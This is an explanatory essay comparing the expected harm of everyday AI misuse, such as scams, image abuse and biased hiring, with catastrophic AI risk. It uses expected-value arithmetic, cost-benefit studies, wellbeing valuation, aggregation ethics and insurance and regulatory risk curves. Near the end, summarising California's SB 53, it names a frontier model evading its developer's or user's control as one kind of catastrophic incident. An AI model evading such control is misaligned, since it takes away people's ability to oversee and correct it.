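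On these numbers, the expected harm from scams is tiny next to that from extinction. Losses of $19 to $53 billion are equivalent to 1,900 to 5,300 deaths at $10 million each. Even with 10¹⁴ future lives, the smallest total in the table, a yearly extinction chance of 1 in 19 billion would equal 5,300 expected deaths. But the same reasoning can also raise the estimate for everyday harm. If small harms can build up to a collapse, as Kasirzadeh argues, and a year of AI-enabled fraud raised the chance of extinction by one in a billion, the expected loss would be 100,000 future lives, far more than the fraud's direct toll. Nobody can estimate an effect that small, so the argument gives no firm ranking unless everyday harm has no effect on extinction at all.

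Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts that future lives count but disputes the arithmetic. He argues that one mistake is to treat a change in the risk over a billion years as a small change in the risk today. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to live out the billion-year future Bostrom describes. Even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires the risk of extinction to be below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent, so even that seemingly tiny chance would require an enormous reduction in risk. People alive now also have little control over the risk a million years from now.

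Thorstad's second objection is that saving humanity from one threat leaves it exposed to the others. Suppose the total risk of extinction stays at 20 percent a century. Humanity can then expect to survive only about four more centuries, because the chances of surviving one century, two centuries and so on add up to four. With ten billion people alive at a time, each living a hundred years, that is about 40 billion expected future lives. Counting them makes extinction about six times as bad as the deaths of the 8 billion people alive today. If the future held 10¹⁴ lives, extinction would be more than 12,000 times as bad (arithmetic).

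Thorstad tests this on an earlier study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the cost of lowering the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent of its current level. One of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a 20 percent total risk per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers the risk in this century only, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

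People who think extinction is very likely therefore have less reason to value the far future, since they expect less of it. They can avoid this conclusion by arguing that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, a hypothesis longtermists call the time of perils. Thorstad mostly sets that hypothesis aside, but even a small probability that it is true would restore the original argument if the future could be large enough. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post that disputes his conclusions, mentions an estimate of 10⁵² future people. Multiplying that by a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching such a future still gives 10⁴⁰ expected lives.

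Another reply is to discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they come. US agencies discount future costs and benefits at rates of 2 to 7 percent a year. If a hundred million people are born each year and each year's births count 3 percent less than the previous year's, all future births together count as about 3.3 billion lives, fewer than the people alive now. Discounting money makes sense because a dollar invested today will buy more later. Discounting lives is harder to justify, because it makes a death in 2226 count for less than three-thousandths of a death today solely due to its date.

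Another objection concerns tiny probabilities. If expected value is all that matters, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10²⁰ lives is better than certainly saving ten million. Critics call a theory that accepts this kind of conclusion fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on how they treat very small probabilities. Some philosophers would ignore chances below some cut-off, such as one in a million.

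A cut-off of that kind would not remove AI extinction from the comparison, because even the sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration gave existential catastrophe a 0.12 percent chance by 2100. It might remove the benefit of a single safety measure, though, if that measure lowers the chance by less than one in a million. The result would also depend on the period over which the risk is measured. Spread evenly over 75 years, a 0.12 percent risk is about 16 in a million each year, which is above the cut-off, but only about 0.3 in a million each week, which is below it.

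### Studies that count only people alive now

Governments can find that catastrophes matter without settling any of this. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case from future generations would justify cutting pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in extinction risk, which voters would not accept. They instead use the standard cost-benefit analysis that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution.

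They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They estimate its probability by combining the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years, 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these give 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent a decade. An American's chance of dying in such an event over the next ten years is then about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

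Their programme of safeguards costs less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. With inputs they consider better (a 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million a life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are about twenty times the cost.

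The weakest input is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of possible worlds that fit the present evidence and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This is plausible but not measured. On their most cautious inputs, the programme fails if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 points (arithmetic). The result also doesn't show what spending on AI safety would achieve, because biosecurity accounts for more than 90 percent of the itemised costs and AI for about 3 percent.

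Their AI probability can also be compared with American scam losses. Ord's 10 percent chance over a century is about 0.1 percent a year. If the catastrophe kills five-ninths of Americans, as they assume, and each life is valued at $7 million, its expected harm is about $1.35 trillion a year. AI-linked scams cost Americans an estimated $2.9 to $8.2 billion. Even at the high end of that range, Ord's probability would have to be more than 160 times too high for scams to be the larger harm (arithmetic).

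Shulman and Thornley also give a calculation that doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Lowering their yearly probability by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth up to $32 billion a year. By the same arithmetic, if AI raised the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 from 1 percent to about 1.05 percent, the extra expected loss to the United States would roughly equal the highest estimate of losses from AI-linked scams there. Biosecurity experts can debate whether AI has that much effect without predicting an unprecedented catastrophe.

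Jones asks how much of national income to spend on lowering the risk of extinction from AI. He starts by noting that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. In his model, people can spend a dollar on consumption now or on making it more likely that they live to consume later. Spending is optimal when the last dollar is worth the same in both uses.

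His main case has a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and a life is valued at $10 million, about 180 times average yearly consumption. The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of GDP.

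Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including extinction risks between zero and 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. With his other inputs unchanged, the best amount is zero at an extinction risk of 0.1 percent. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as unable to say exactly what the right number is.

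These zero results matter for the comparison because even a 0.1 percent chance over ten years of killing 8 billion people would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year, or $8 trillion at $10 million per death, which is much more than the harm from scams. Expected harm measures how bad a risk is, but a government deciding where to spend also needs to know how much of that harm the money would prevent. A bank's fraud checks might prevent more expected harm per dollar than a safety programme against a far larger risk.

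Growiec and Prettner reach a more demanding conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that even if advanced AI raises economic growth to 30 percent a year, society should refuse to develop it unless the one-off chance of extinction is below 0.28 percent. If stopping isn't possible, people should pay at least 10 percent of their consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. Their conclusion differs from Jones's partly because they compare a risky future with a safe one that costs a share of consumption, so their figure is the most that complete safety is worth. Jones assumes that spending reduces the risk only partly, with diminishing returns.

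### Comparing a measured toll with a guessed probability

An expected-value calculation uses the average of the probability estimates, so uncertainty about a probability does not make it count for less, and high estimates pull the average up. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, and its concerned group put it at 20 percent. Someone who gives 95 percent weight to the sceptics and 5 percent to the concerned group ends up with 1.1 percent, about nine times the sceptics' figure.

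The ordinary (arithmetic) average is sensitive to very high estimates. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which multiplies n estimates and takes the nth root, because very high estimates affect it less. With equal weights, the two groups' geometric mean is about 1.5 percent and their ordinary average is 10 percent. The ordinary average is right for expected harm if each group is equally likely to be correct. The geometric mean is reasonable for someone who thinks both groups are partly right and the truth lies between them.

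Many people also dislike acting on unknown odds, and Thorstad lists this aversion to ambiguity among the reasons to resist spending on existential risk. But it can favour spending on either catastrophic risk or everyday harms. A cautious official who fears that the probability of catastrophe is at the top of the range will want to spend more on preventing it. One who fears that the safeguards would do nothing will prefer to spend on preventing fraud, where a bank can count the money it saves.

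Better data on scams would do little to settle the comparison. Estimates of the toll from AI-linked scams range from under $10 billion to around $100 billion, a factor of about ten. The expected harm of a catastrophe that kills at least a million people ranges in the table from $17 billion to $3.5 trillion, a factor of about 200, and heavy tails would widen that range further. Kasirzadeh warns that data on unprecedented risks are scarce and that existential threats are hard to quantify at all. Evidence that reduced the uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe, even by a factor of ten, would therefore help more than an exact count of scam losses.

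The two figures also cover different periods. The $19 to $53 billion is for one recent year, while the panel's 21.5 percent covers the period to 2030 and includes the AI progress the experts expected. Losses reported to the FBI have lately grown by about 25 percent a year. If losses from AI-linked scams grew at that rate, they would average $31 to $87 billion a year over five years, and the break-even size would rise to between $0.7 and $1.8 trillion (arithmetic). Saeri and colleagues dropped their original $10 billion threshold for catastrophe partly because some AI risks already cost more than that every year.

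More capable models could increase both harms, but probably at different rates, which could change their ranking. Better models make scams cheaper to run, but victims have limited money and banks adapt. The chance of a catastrophe might stay low until a model can help with the hardest step of an attack, then rise quickly.

The constant rate of 4.7 percent a year does not account for this possibility. If the chance instead roughly doubled every year and still added up to 21.5 percent over five years, it would be 0.8 percent in the first year and 11.7 percent in the fifth. With scam losses at $53 billion a year, the break-even size would be $6.8 trillion in the first year and about $450 billion in the fifth. If scam losses had grown by 25 percent a year, the fifth-year figure would be about $1.1 trillion.

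## Weighing harm by how bad it is for each victim

The totals so far include only money and deaths, so they include a stolen $1,000 but not a year of panic attacks. Weighting by severity requires a measure of how badly each victim suffers and a decision about whether many small harms can add up to a large one.

### One unit for unlike harms

Health economists measure harm in years of healthy life. A disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is one such year lost. Dying 40 years early counts as 40 DALYs. Disability weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for death, so living for a year with a condition weighted 0.1 counts as 0.1 DALYs. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of full health gained or kept.

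The UK Home Office uses this approach to estimate the cost of crime. In *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*, Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026) take each injury that a type of crime can cause and multiply its likelihood, the percentage by which it lowers quality of life, its duration in years and £70,000, the official value of a year in full health. A broken bone lowers quality of life by 10.3 percent for about six weeks, so each one is valued at £830. They then add other costs, including lost work, health care and policing.

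Pricing injuries this way changes which crimes seem most harmful overall. In the year to March 2020, England and Wales had about 3.7 million frauds against individuals, which cost £7.3 billion in total. Sexual offences other than rape were about half as common, at 1.9 million, but cost £12.3 billion. Most of the difference comes from emotional harm, which Haslam and colleagues put at £4,210 per sexual offence of this kind and £360 per fraud.

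DALYs and QALYs capture illness and injury better than shame or loneliness. The wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, covers all four. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's manual for appraising policy, defines it as a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. Analysts look for statistical links between events and the life satisfaction people report, rather than asking people how much an event hurt them.

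HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* gives the central value of a WELLBY as £13,000. *Measuring life satisfaction*, a guide from the British housing charity HACT, gives the official range as £10,000 to £16,000. The Treasury chose the low value to be consistent with the value of a QALY. A QALY is worth £70,000, so the low value implies that a year of full health is worth seven points of life satisfaction. The high value comes from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. All three WELLBY values are in 2019 prices, so the figures below are somewhat low.

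### Intimate-image abuse as an example

The Home Office tables don't include intimate-image abuse, so this example uses inputs from the most similar offences. The number of victims is UNICEF's estimate of 1.2 million children in 11 countries in one year.

The low case assumes that these children suffer the same harm as victims of sexual offences other than rape. Haslam and colleagues assume that 23 percent of those victims suffer fear, 18 percent anxiety or panic attacks and 8 percent depression. Averaged over all victims, that lowers quality of life by about 4 percent, or 0.3 points of life satisfaction. The high case assumes that every child has moderate anxiety, which lowers quality of life by 13.3 percent, or 0.9 points. The durations also come from the Home Office, and for anxiety they are two months after a non-violent crime and about a year and a half after a "semi-violent" one, a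 class that includes sexual offences other than rape.

| Input | Low case | High case | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1 |
| Average loss of life satisfaction | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | 3 |
| Duration | 2 months | 18 months | 9 |
| WELLBYs lost | 60,000 | 1.62 million | 27 |
| Value at £13,000 each | £0.8 billion (about $1 billion) | £21 billion (about $28 billion) | 27 |

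At an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, the harm per victim comes to £650 in the low case and £17,550 in the high case. The Home Office's estimate of £4,210 is between the two, and its estimate for the physical and emotional harm of a rape, £26,340, is higher than both.

Duration matters most in this range. The Home Office prices a case of anxiety at £1,550 after a non-violent crime and £14,660 after a semi-violent one, so the result for image abuse could change ninefold depending on which category an official chose. The evidence on whether the harm lasts is mixed. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal supplementary Green Book guidance* warns that effects on wellbeing may fade because people adapt to some changes. But an image can resurface, and the woman from Brazil who searched social media every week for years had not adapted.

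The number of victims could matter as much as duration. The count of 1.2 million victims leaves out adults and most of the world's children. If 600 million people aged 12 to 17 are online and the 2 percent average from UNICEF's nine-country analysis holds everywhere, there would be 12 million victims and both totals would rise tenfold, though applying that average to countries nobody surveyed is a guess. The choice between £10,000 and £16,000 per WELLBY changes the result by a factor of only 1.6.

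### Adding it to the scam toll

Scams also cause distress, which the $19 to $53 billion leaves out. *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026) values this distress at £613 per case of fraud against individuals in England and Wales, compared with a financial loss of £1,008. The estimate covers only fear, depression and anxiety, so it is probably too low. If AI-linked scams worldwide cause emotional harm in the same proportion to money lost, it adds $12 to $32 billion. Including image abuse at $1 to $28 billion brings the total to $32 to $113 billion a year. Dividing that total by the panel's 4.7 percent yearly probability raises the break-even size to between $0.7 and $2.4 trillion.

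Deaths in a catastrophe must be valued the same way. Haslam and colleagues value the harm to a homicide victim, who loses 42 years of life on average, at £2.25 million, or about $3 million. At that value, a 4.7 percent yearly chance of a million deaths is an expected harm of about $140 billion a year, rather than the $470 billion given by $10 million per death. The upper estimate for everyday harm is not far below $140 billion, and adding the worldwide guess for image abuse would raise it well above that. But a million deaths is the panel's minimum. If the average catastrophe on that scale killed 6 million people, the lower of the two averages calculated earlier, the expected harm would be about $840 billion a year.

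A comparison that uses the American figure of $10 million per death should also value a healthy year about three times as highly. The estimate of everyday harm would then rise too, but by less, because the dollar value of the stolen money wouldn't change.

### Why discrimination does not fit

Putting a value on the harm to each victim requires victims who can report it. A woman marked down by a hiring model may never learn of it, and her reported life satisfaction may not change. If she has long faced such injustice, she may have lowered her expectations, and a survey would then record little loss.

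When a biased system rejects one applicant, someone else usually gets the job, and the second person's gain may cancel the first person's loss when the two are added up. For theft, HM Treasury avoids this problem by counting only the victim's loss, but the applicant who gets the job has done nothing wrong, and the gain is real. Pricing the harm by lost wages also gives discrimination less weight when the people it affects already earn less, much as the American hospital software rated Black patients healthier because the health system spent less on them.

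Official methods therefore leave discrimination out of the total. HM Treasury asks analysts to describe separately how a policy affects groups protected by equality law. The Delphi study's severity scale likewise describes discrimination only in words.

HM Treasury's guidance offers a partial solution called a switching value. The analyst asks how large an unpriced harm would have to be to change the decision, then judges whether that size is plausible. The hypothetical screening system described earlier caused 100,000 extra rejections a year. For the total to match the low estimate for scams, each rejection would have to cost the applicant $190,000, which is too much for most jobs. If a hundred such systems were in use, the figure would fall to $1,900, which is easy to believe. The comparison therefore depends on how many biased systems are in use, which is unknown. The calculation also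 leaves out the wrong of unequal treatment, which may not depend on what the applicant lost.

### Whether small harms add up

The sums above assume that enough small harms equal one large harm. The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* (2026) puts the full cost of a homicide at £3.83 million and that of a fraud against an individual at £2,880. Adjusting both estimates to the same year's prices gives about 1,600 frauds per homicide, so a million frauds cost as much as about 630 homicides. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes moral sense to equate harms in this way.

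In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines an accident at a television station during a World Cup match. Equipment has fallen on a technician, Jones, who is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes, and millions are watching. Scanlon concludes that they should free Jones at once, however many viewers there are. On his account, a principle must be justifiable to each person separately. Each viewer can complain only of missing part of a match, and no viewer suffers the combined disappointment of all of them.

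Scanlon's reasoning favours preventing one death over sparing a million people a scam loss. The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500, and nobody who lost that much has a complaint nearly as strong as that of someone who would die. The number of people can still decide between equally serious harms, so Scanlon would save two lives over one.

In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross defends full aggregation, arguing that enough headaches could outweigh a human life. Suppose that one death is less bad than some large number of people each suffering a slightly smaller harm, and that this is less bad than a still larger number each suffering a harm slightly smaller than that. After enough steps, the harm is a headache. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either identify a step that fails or deny that "worse than" carries over from step to step.

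Norcross also points to speed limits. A lower limit would save lives, yet most people accept a higher one because it is convenient for millions of drivers. Ordinary policy therefore does trade deaths for small benefits. The example is weaker support for letting someone die to prevent scam losses, because most drivers gain from the higher limit and share its risk, while the person who dies so that a million others keep their $500 may gain nothing.

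For Norcross, the million scam victims outweigh the one death if their total losses are large enough. Losses of $500 each add up to $500 million, which equals 50 deaths valued at $10 million each.

Alex Voorhoeve takes a position between these in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). He allows smaller harms to add up, but only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest claim at stake. A harm is serious enough if a person could reasonably spare herself from it instead of saving a stranger from the greater harm. If she may save her own leg instead of a stranger's life, then enough lost legs can outweigh one death. She may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches never count against a death.

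By this test, most scam losses don't count against a death, because few people think that someone may keep $500 and let a stranger die. The most serious losses still count, because many people think that someone may refuse to give up her home and all her retirement savings, even to save a life. In Gallup's survey, 21 percent of respondents reported severe financial hardship for their household. At that rate, a million scams would leave about 210,000 households in severe hardship, and on Voorhoeve's view, the losses of those that lost nearly everything could together outweigh one death.

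The most awkward feature of Voorhoeve's view is that a choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose a regulator could prevent only one of these: one death, the ruin of 10,000 households, or ten million losses of $2,000. Ruin is comparable to death, so the households outweigh the death. A $2,000 loss may be comparable to ruin, so with enough victims the small losses outweigh the households. But a $2,000 loss is not comparable to death, so the death outweighs the small losses. Under Voorhoeve's view, the regulator should protect the households when all three options are available, but should prevent the small losses instead if the death can no longer be prevented. Voorhoeve accepts this result, but a regulator who had to explain it to the ruined households might not.

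The three philosophers disagree much less about the worst everyday harms. A boy who kills himself after extortionists send him a fake nude has lost as much as someone who dies in a pandemic, so even Scanlon would count the two deaths equally. If both harms were certain, the larger number of deaths would be a reason to prevent the catastrophe first, since it could kill a million people and investigators have linked only a few suicides to AI images.

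Scanlon's comparison is harder to apply because the catastrophe is not certain. A 4.7 percent yearly chance of a million deaths gives a randomly chosen person about a 1 in 170,000 risk of dying each year, an expected loss of about $59 if each death is valued at $10 million. If people's complaints depend on the risk they face in advance, a pensioner with a high chance of losing her savings has a stronger complaint than anyone facing the catastrophe. If complaints depend on what actually happens to people, those who would die have the strongest. Philosophers in Scanlon's tradition disagree about which to use, and for rare disasters the choice can change which harm ranks as worse.

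### The UN test of severity

Companies that assess their effects on people often follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, the severity of a harm depends on how grave it is for those affected (its scale), how many people it affects (its scope), and whether anyone can put it right. The Principles don't multiply scale by scope. According to the UN human rights office's 2012 guide, a harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone.

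Fake sexual images of a single child could therefore qualify as severe because of their gravity, and a fraud that reaches millions could qualify because of its scope. A pandemic would qualify on both grounds. Systematic discrimination can qualify even if nobody puts a monetary value on the harm, since the test concerns people's rights. The guide ranks severity above probability, so a company could not dismiss a grave harm just because it is unlikely.

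The test works well for keeping a company from ignoring a whole kind of harm. It is less useful for choosing between harms that both qualify, because it has no rule for weighing a grave injury to one person against lesser injuries to a million people. Under the Principles, companies that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe, but this does not settle the dispute between Scanlon and Norcross.

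### Extra weight for the worse-off

Losing a given amount of money does more harm to a poorer person. To account for this, HM Treasury calculates a weight for each group by dividing the national median income by the group's median income and raising the result to the power of 1.3. A group on half the national median gets a weight of about 2.5, so a loss of £1,000 counts as about £2,500. A group on twice the median gets a weight of about 0.4. HM Treasury requires analysts to show the unweighted figures as well.

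Weighting losses by victims' income could raise or lower the estimated harm from scams. The $19 to $53 billion lost to AI-linked scams would count as $47 to $130 billion if victims typically had half the median income, or $8 to $22 billion if they had twice the median. Gallup found that poorer households suffer more hardship from a given loss, but scammers can take more from people who have more. Investment scams, the costliest type in the FBI's figures, depend on victims with savings.

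Weighting losses by income alone can misjudge the harm to older people. People aged 60 and over filed 14 percent of the FBI's AI-related complaints but bore 39 percent of the losses (calculated). The formula treats a retired woman on a small pension as poorer than a young worker with a good salary and no savings, even if she has a large sum saved, so it can overstate her loss. It can also understate her loss, because she has few working years left to earn the money back and each dollar matters more to her as her savings run out.

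Applying the same weights to a catastrophe raises its total too. The Treasury's formula gives a person on a sixth of American income, roughly the world average, a weight of about 10, which raises the income-based value of a life from $1.7 million to roughly $17 million. If scam victims were equally poor, both totals would rise about tenfold and the ranking would stay the same. But scam victims are probably richer on average than the victims of a global pandemic would be, since scammers can only take money from people who have it. Extra weight for the poor therefore tends to favour preventing the catastrophe.

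Weights for other kinds of disadvantage could instead raise everyday harms relative to catastrophes. Hoffmann notes that AI-made intimate images overwhelmingly harm women and girls, and income weights don't reflect that. If a government counted every harm to a child double, the estimate for image abuse would double to between $2 and $56 billion, because it covers only child victims. The expected toll of a disaster that killed people of all ages at the same rate would rise by only about 30 percent, since roughly three in ten people are under 18.

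## Counting harm by single event or by yearly total

Event-size weighting depends on how many losses arrive at once, unlike severity weighting, which depends on how much each victim loses. Insurers measure the largest single event and the yearly total separately, because a company that could pay for ten storms spread over ten years may go bankrupt if all ten hit in the same year.

### Two curves for the same losses

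Insurers use computer models to simulate many years of storms and earthquakes, then draw two curves. The occurrence exceedance probability curve shows the chance that the largest single event in a year costs more than a given amount. The aggregate exceedance probability curve shows the chance that all the year's events together cost more than that amount.

Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, illustrate the difference with four years of invented losses. The first year has one loss of 100, the second has none, the third has losses of 500 and 300, and the fourth has one loss of 100. No single event costs more than 500, so the chance of exceeding 500 is zero on the single-event curve. Only the third year's total, 800, exceeds 500, so the chance is 25 percent on the yearly-total curve. Without the loss of 300, the two curves would be identical.

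The single-event and yearly-total curves diverge when a second event in the same year is likely. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an actuarial paper, plots both for the deadliest hurricanes to hit the mainland United States between 1851 and 2010. Few years had more than one such hurricane, so the curves are almost the same. The paper also simulates ten years with ten losses each, and there the choice of curve changes which years rank worst. Year three's largest loss was bigger than year nine's (1,713 against 1,644), but year nine had the larger total (5,400 against 4,590).

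Scams are an extreme case, because tens of thousands of them happen every year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-assisted scams take $40,000 from each of 25,000 people each year, and that a disaster costing $50 billion has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year.

| Measure (arithmetic) | Scams | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one event costs more than $1 million | 0% | 1% |
| Chance that the year's total exceeds $1 million | 100% | 1% |
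| Chance that the year's total exceeds $2 billion | 0% | 1% |
| Expected cost of the year's largest event | $40,000 | $500 million |
| Expected total for the year | $1 billion | $500 million |

The scams have twice the expected harm of the disaster, but they do not appear on the single-event curve at losses of $40,000 or more. On the yearly-total curve, they rank first for every loss below $1 billion. They do not appear above $1 billion because their yearly total never exceeds that amount.

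The area under the yearly-total curve equals the expected loss for the year, which is the expected harm used in the earlier comparison with catastrophes. The area under the single-event curve equals only the expected size of the year's largest event. Ranking harms by single events therefore ignores every loss in a year except the largest, which usually leaves out little of the harm from hurricanes but almost all of the harm from scams.

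Insurers need both curves for different decisions. Homer and Li explain that insurers often use the single-event curve to decide how much reinsurance to buy, and that the rating agency AM Best asks them for the hurricane loss they should expect to exceed once in 100 years. The yearly total matters for contracts that limit an insurer's losses over a whole year. Similarly, a government should look at single events to judge whether its hospitals could cope with an attack, and at yearly totals to judge how much harm it could prevent.

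The example assumes that the scams are independent, so chance alone would change the number of victims by less than 1 percent in a typical year, and the loss is almost certain. But a new model that made every scammer more persuasive at once could double the year's total without making any single scam larger, and the single-event curve would not show the change.

### Frequency–fatality curves

Regulators of dams and chemical plants use frequency–fatality curves, or F–N curves, which plot a number of deaths, N, against the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both axes are usually logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold change. The regulator draws a line on the chart and considers a plant too dangerous if its curve rises above the line.

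The slope of the line determines how much rarer a larger accident must be. If the slope is minus one, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, so ten accidents with one death each count the same as one accident with ten deaths. If the slope is minus two, the larger accident must be a hundred times as rare, so one accident with ten deaths counts as much as a hundred accidents with one death each.

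Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. On a graph of accident frequency against deaths, with both on logarithmic scales, a line through that point with a slope of minus one would allow an accident killing 500 or more once in 50,000 years. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many dams, uses a slope of minus one. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants have used a slope of minus two, allowing accidents that kill 10 or more once in 100,000 years and accidents that kill 100 or more once in 10 million years.

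A line of this kind can give strange results because it limits the frequency of each size of accident separately, not the total expected deaths. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year for one death or more, with a slope of minus one, so that it is 1 in 10,000 for ten deaths or more. A plant whose only possible accident would kill ten people and has a yearly chance of 1.1 in 10,000 would fail, with 0.0011 expected deaths a year. A plant that could have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, each as frequent as the line allows, would pass with about 0.0075 expected deaths a year, nearly seven times as many.

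The slope matters much more for AI than for dams because an AI catastrophe could be much larger. At the yearly probability of 4.7 percent derived from the Delphi panel's estimate, a catastrophe that kills a million people causes 47,000 expected deaths a year. Scam losses of $53 billion are equivalent to 5,300 deaths at $10 million each, so the catastrophe is about nine times as bad when every death counts equally. If an event with N deaths instead counts as N squared, as with a slope of minus two, and the scams count as 5,300 separate deaths, the catastrophe is about 9 million times as bad. Even raising N to the power of 1.2 makes it about 140 times as bad.

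Giving extra weight to larger events could also reverse the ranking in the case where scams came out ahead. A catastrophe that costs $100 billion and kills nobody has an expected harm of $4.7 billion a year. To match scam losses of $19 to $53 billion a year, each dollar lost in the catastrophe would have to count as much as 4 to 11 dollars lost to scams.

### Whether people want the extra weight

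There is only weak evidence that the public fears large accidents more, which a regulator might offer as a reason to give them extra weight. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) examined proposals to measure an accident's social cost by raising the number of deaths to some power, usually above one. Drawing on several empirical studies, they concluded that people neither understood nor agreed on the matter well enough to justify any such formula.

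They also argued that the number of deaths is the wrong input for a formula. People react to an accident partly because of what they infer from it about future accidents. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody, but it led to costly new regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power. Some AI incidents have a similar effect. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. The loss was small compared with the national totals, but it showed other companies that a video call no longer proved who was on it.

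Later research has mostly supported their doubts. In an experiment Rheinberger reported in 2010, lay people and hazard experts judged risks of 1 to 100 deaths, and neither group gave large accidents more than proportional weight. Rheinberger and Treich (2017) reviewed the wider literature in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* and found little evidence that people are averse to catastrophes in this sense.

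Fairness can be an argument for giving large accidents less weight. Ralph Keeney pointed out in 1980 that a wish to share risk fairly can conflict with a wish to avoid large accidents. Suppose a policy could either kill one particular person for certain or give each of two people an independent 50 percent chance of dying. Both options cause one expected death, and many people would choose the second because it is fairer, even though it has a 25 percent chance of killing both people.

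Giving slightly less weight to each death in a larger event would matter for AI. If an event with N deaths counted as N to the power of 0.84, a catastrophe that killed a million people would be only as bad as scams that cost $53 billion a year (arithmetic). The experiment is not a good reason to adopt this weight, because people's preferences about 100 deaths are weak evidence of their preferences about a million. But it does mean that we cannot settle the comparison by appealing to the public's supposed fear of large accidents.

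Better arguments are based on the effects of large events. Suppose a region's hospitals can treat 200 poisoning victims at a time, and that everyone they treat survives and everyone else dies. Ten accidents with 100 victims each, on different days, would kill nobody, but one accident with 1,000 victims would kill 800. Large events can also destroy the institutions that survivors depend on. If a flood kills half the people in a town, the rest may lose their school, their employers and the neighbours who would have helped them rebuild. The same number of deaths spread across a country would leave every town's institutions working.

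Both arguments show that large events cause more harm, but a careful estimate would already include that harm. The death toll includes the 800 deaths, so a regulator who also gave that accident extra weight for its size would count the overwhelmed hospitals twice. Extra weight makes more sense when the estimate omits such effects. For example, the panel's million-death threshold includes people who die because hospitals are full, but not the loss of schools or governments. Everyday harms can also weaken institutions, as when fraud makes people wary of real shops, and the scam totals omit that effect.

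### What counts as a single incident in AI law

American state laws on frontier AI count harm by event. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

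New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition as California's. New York's amended RAISE Act sets thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion from a single incident, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An earlier New York State Senate text of the bill set them at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion and did not require a single incident. Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with California's thresholds and wording. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

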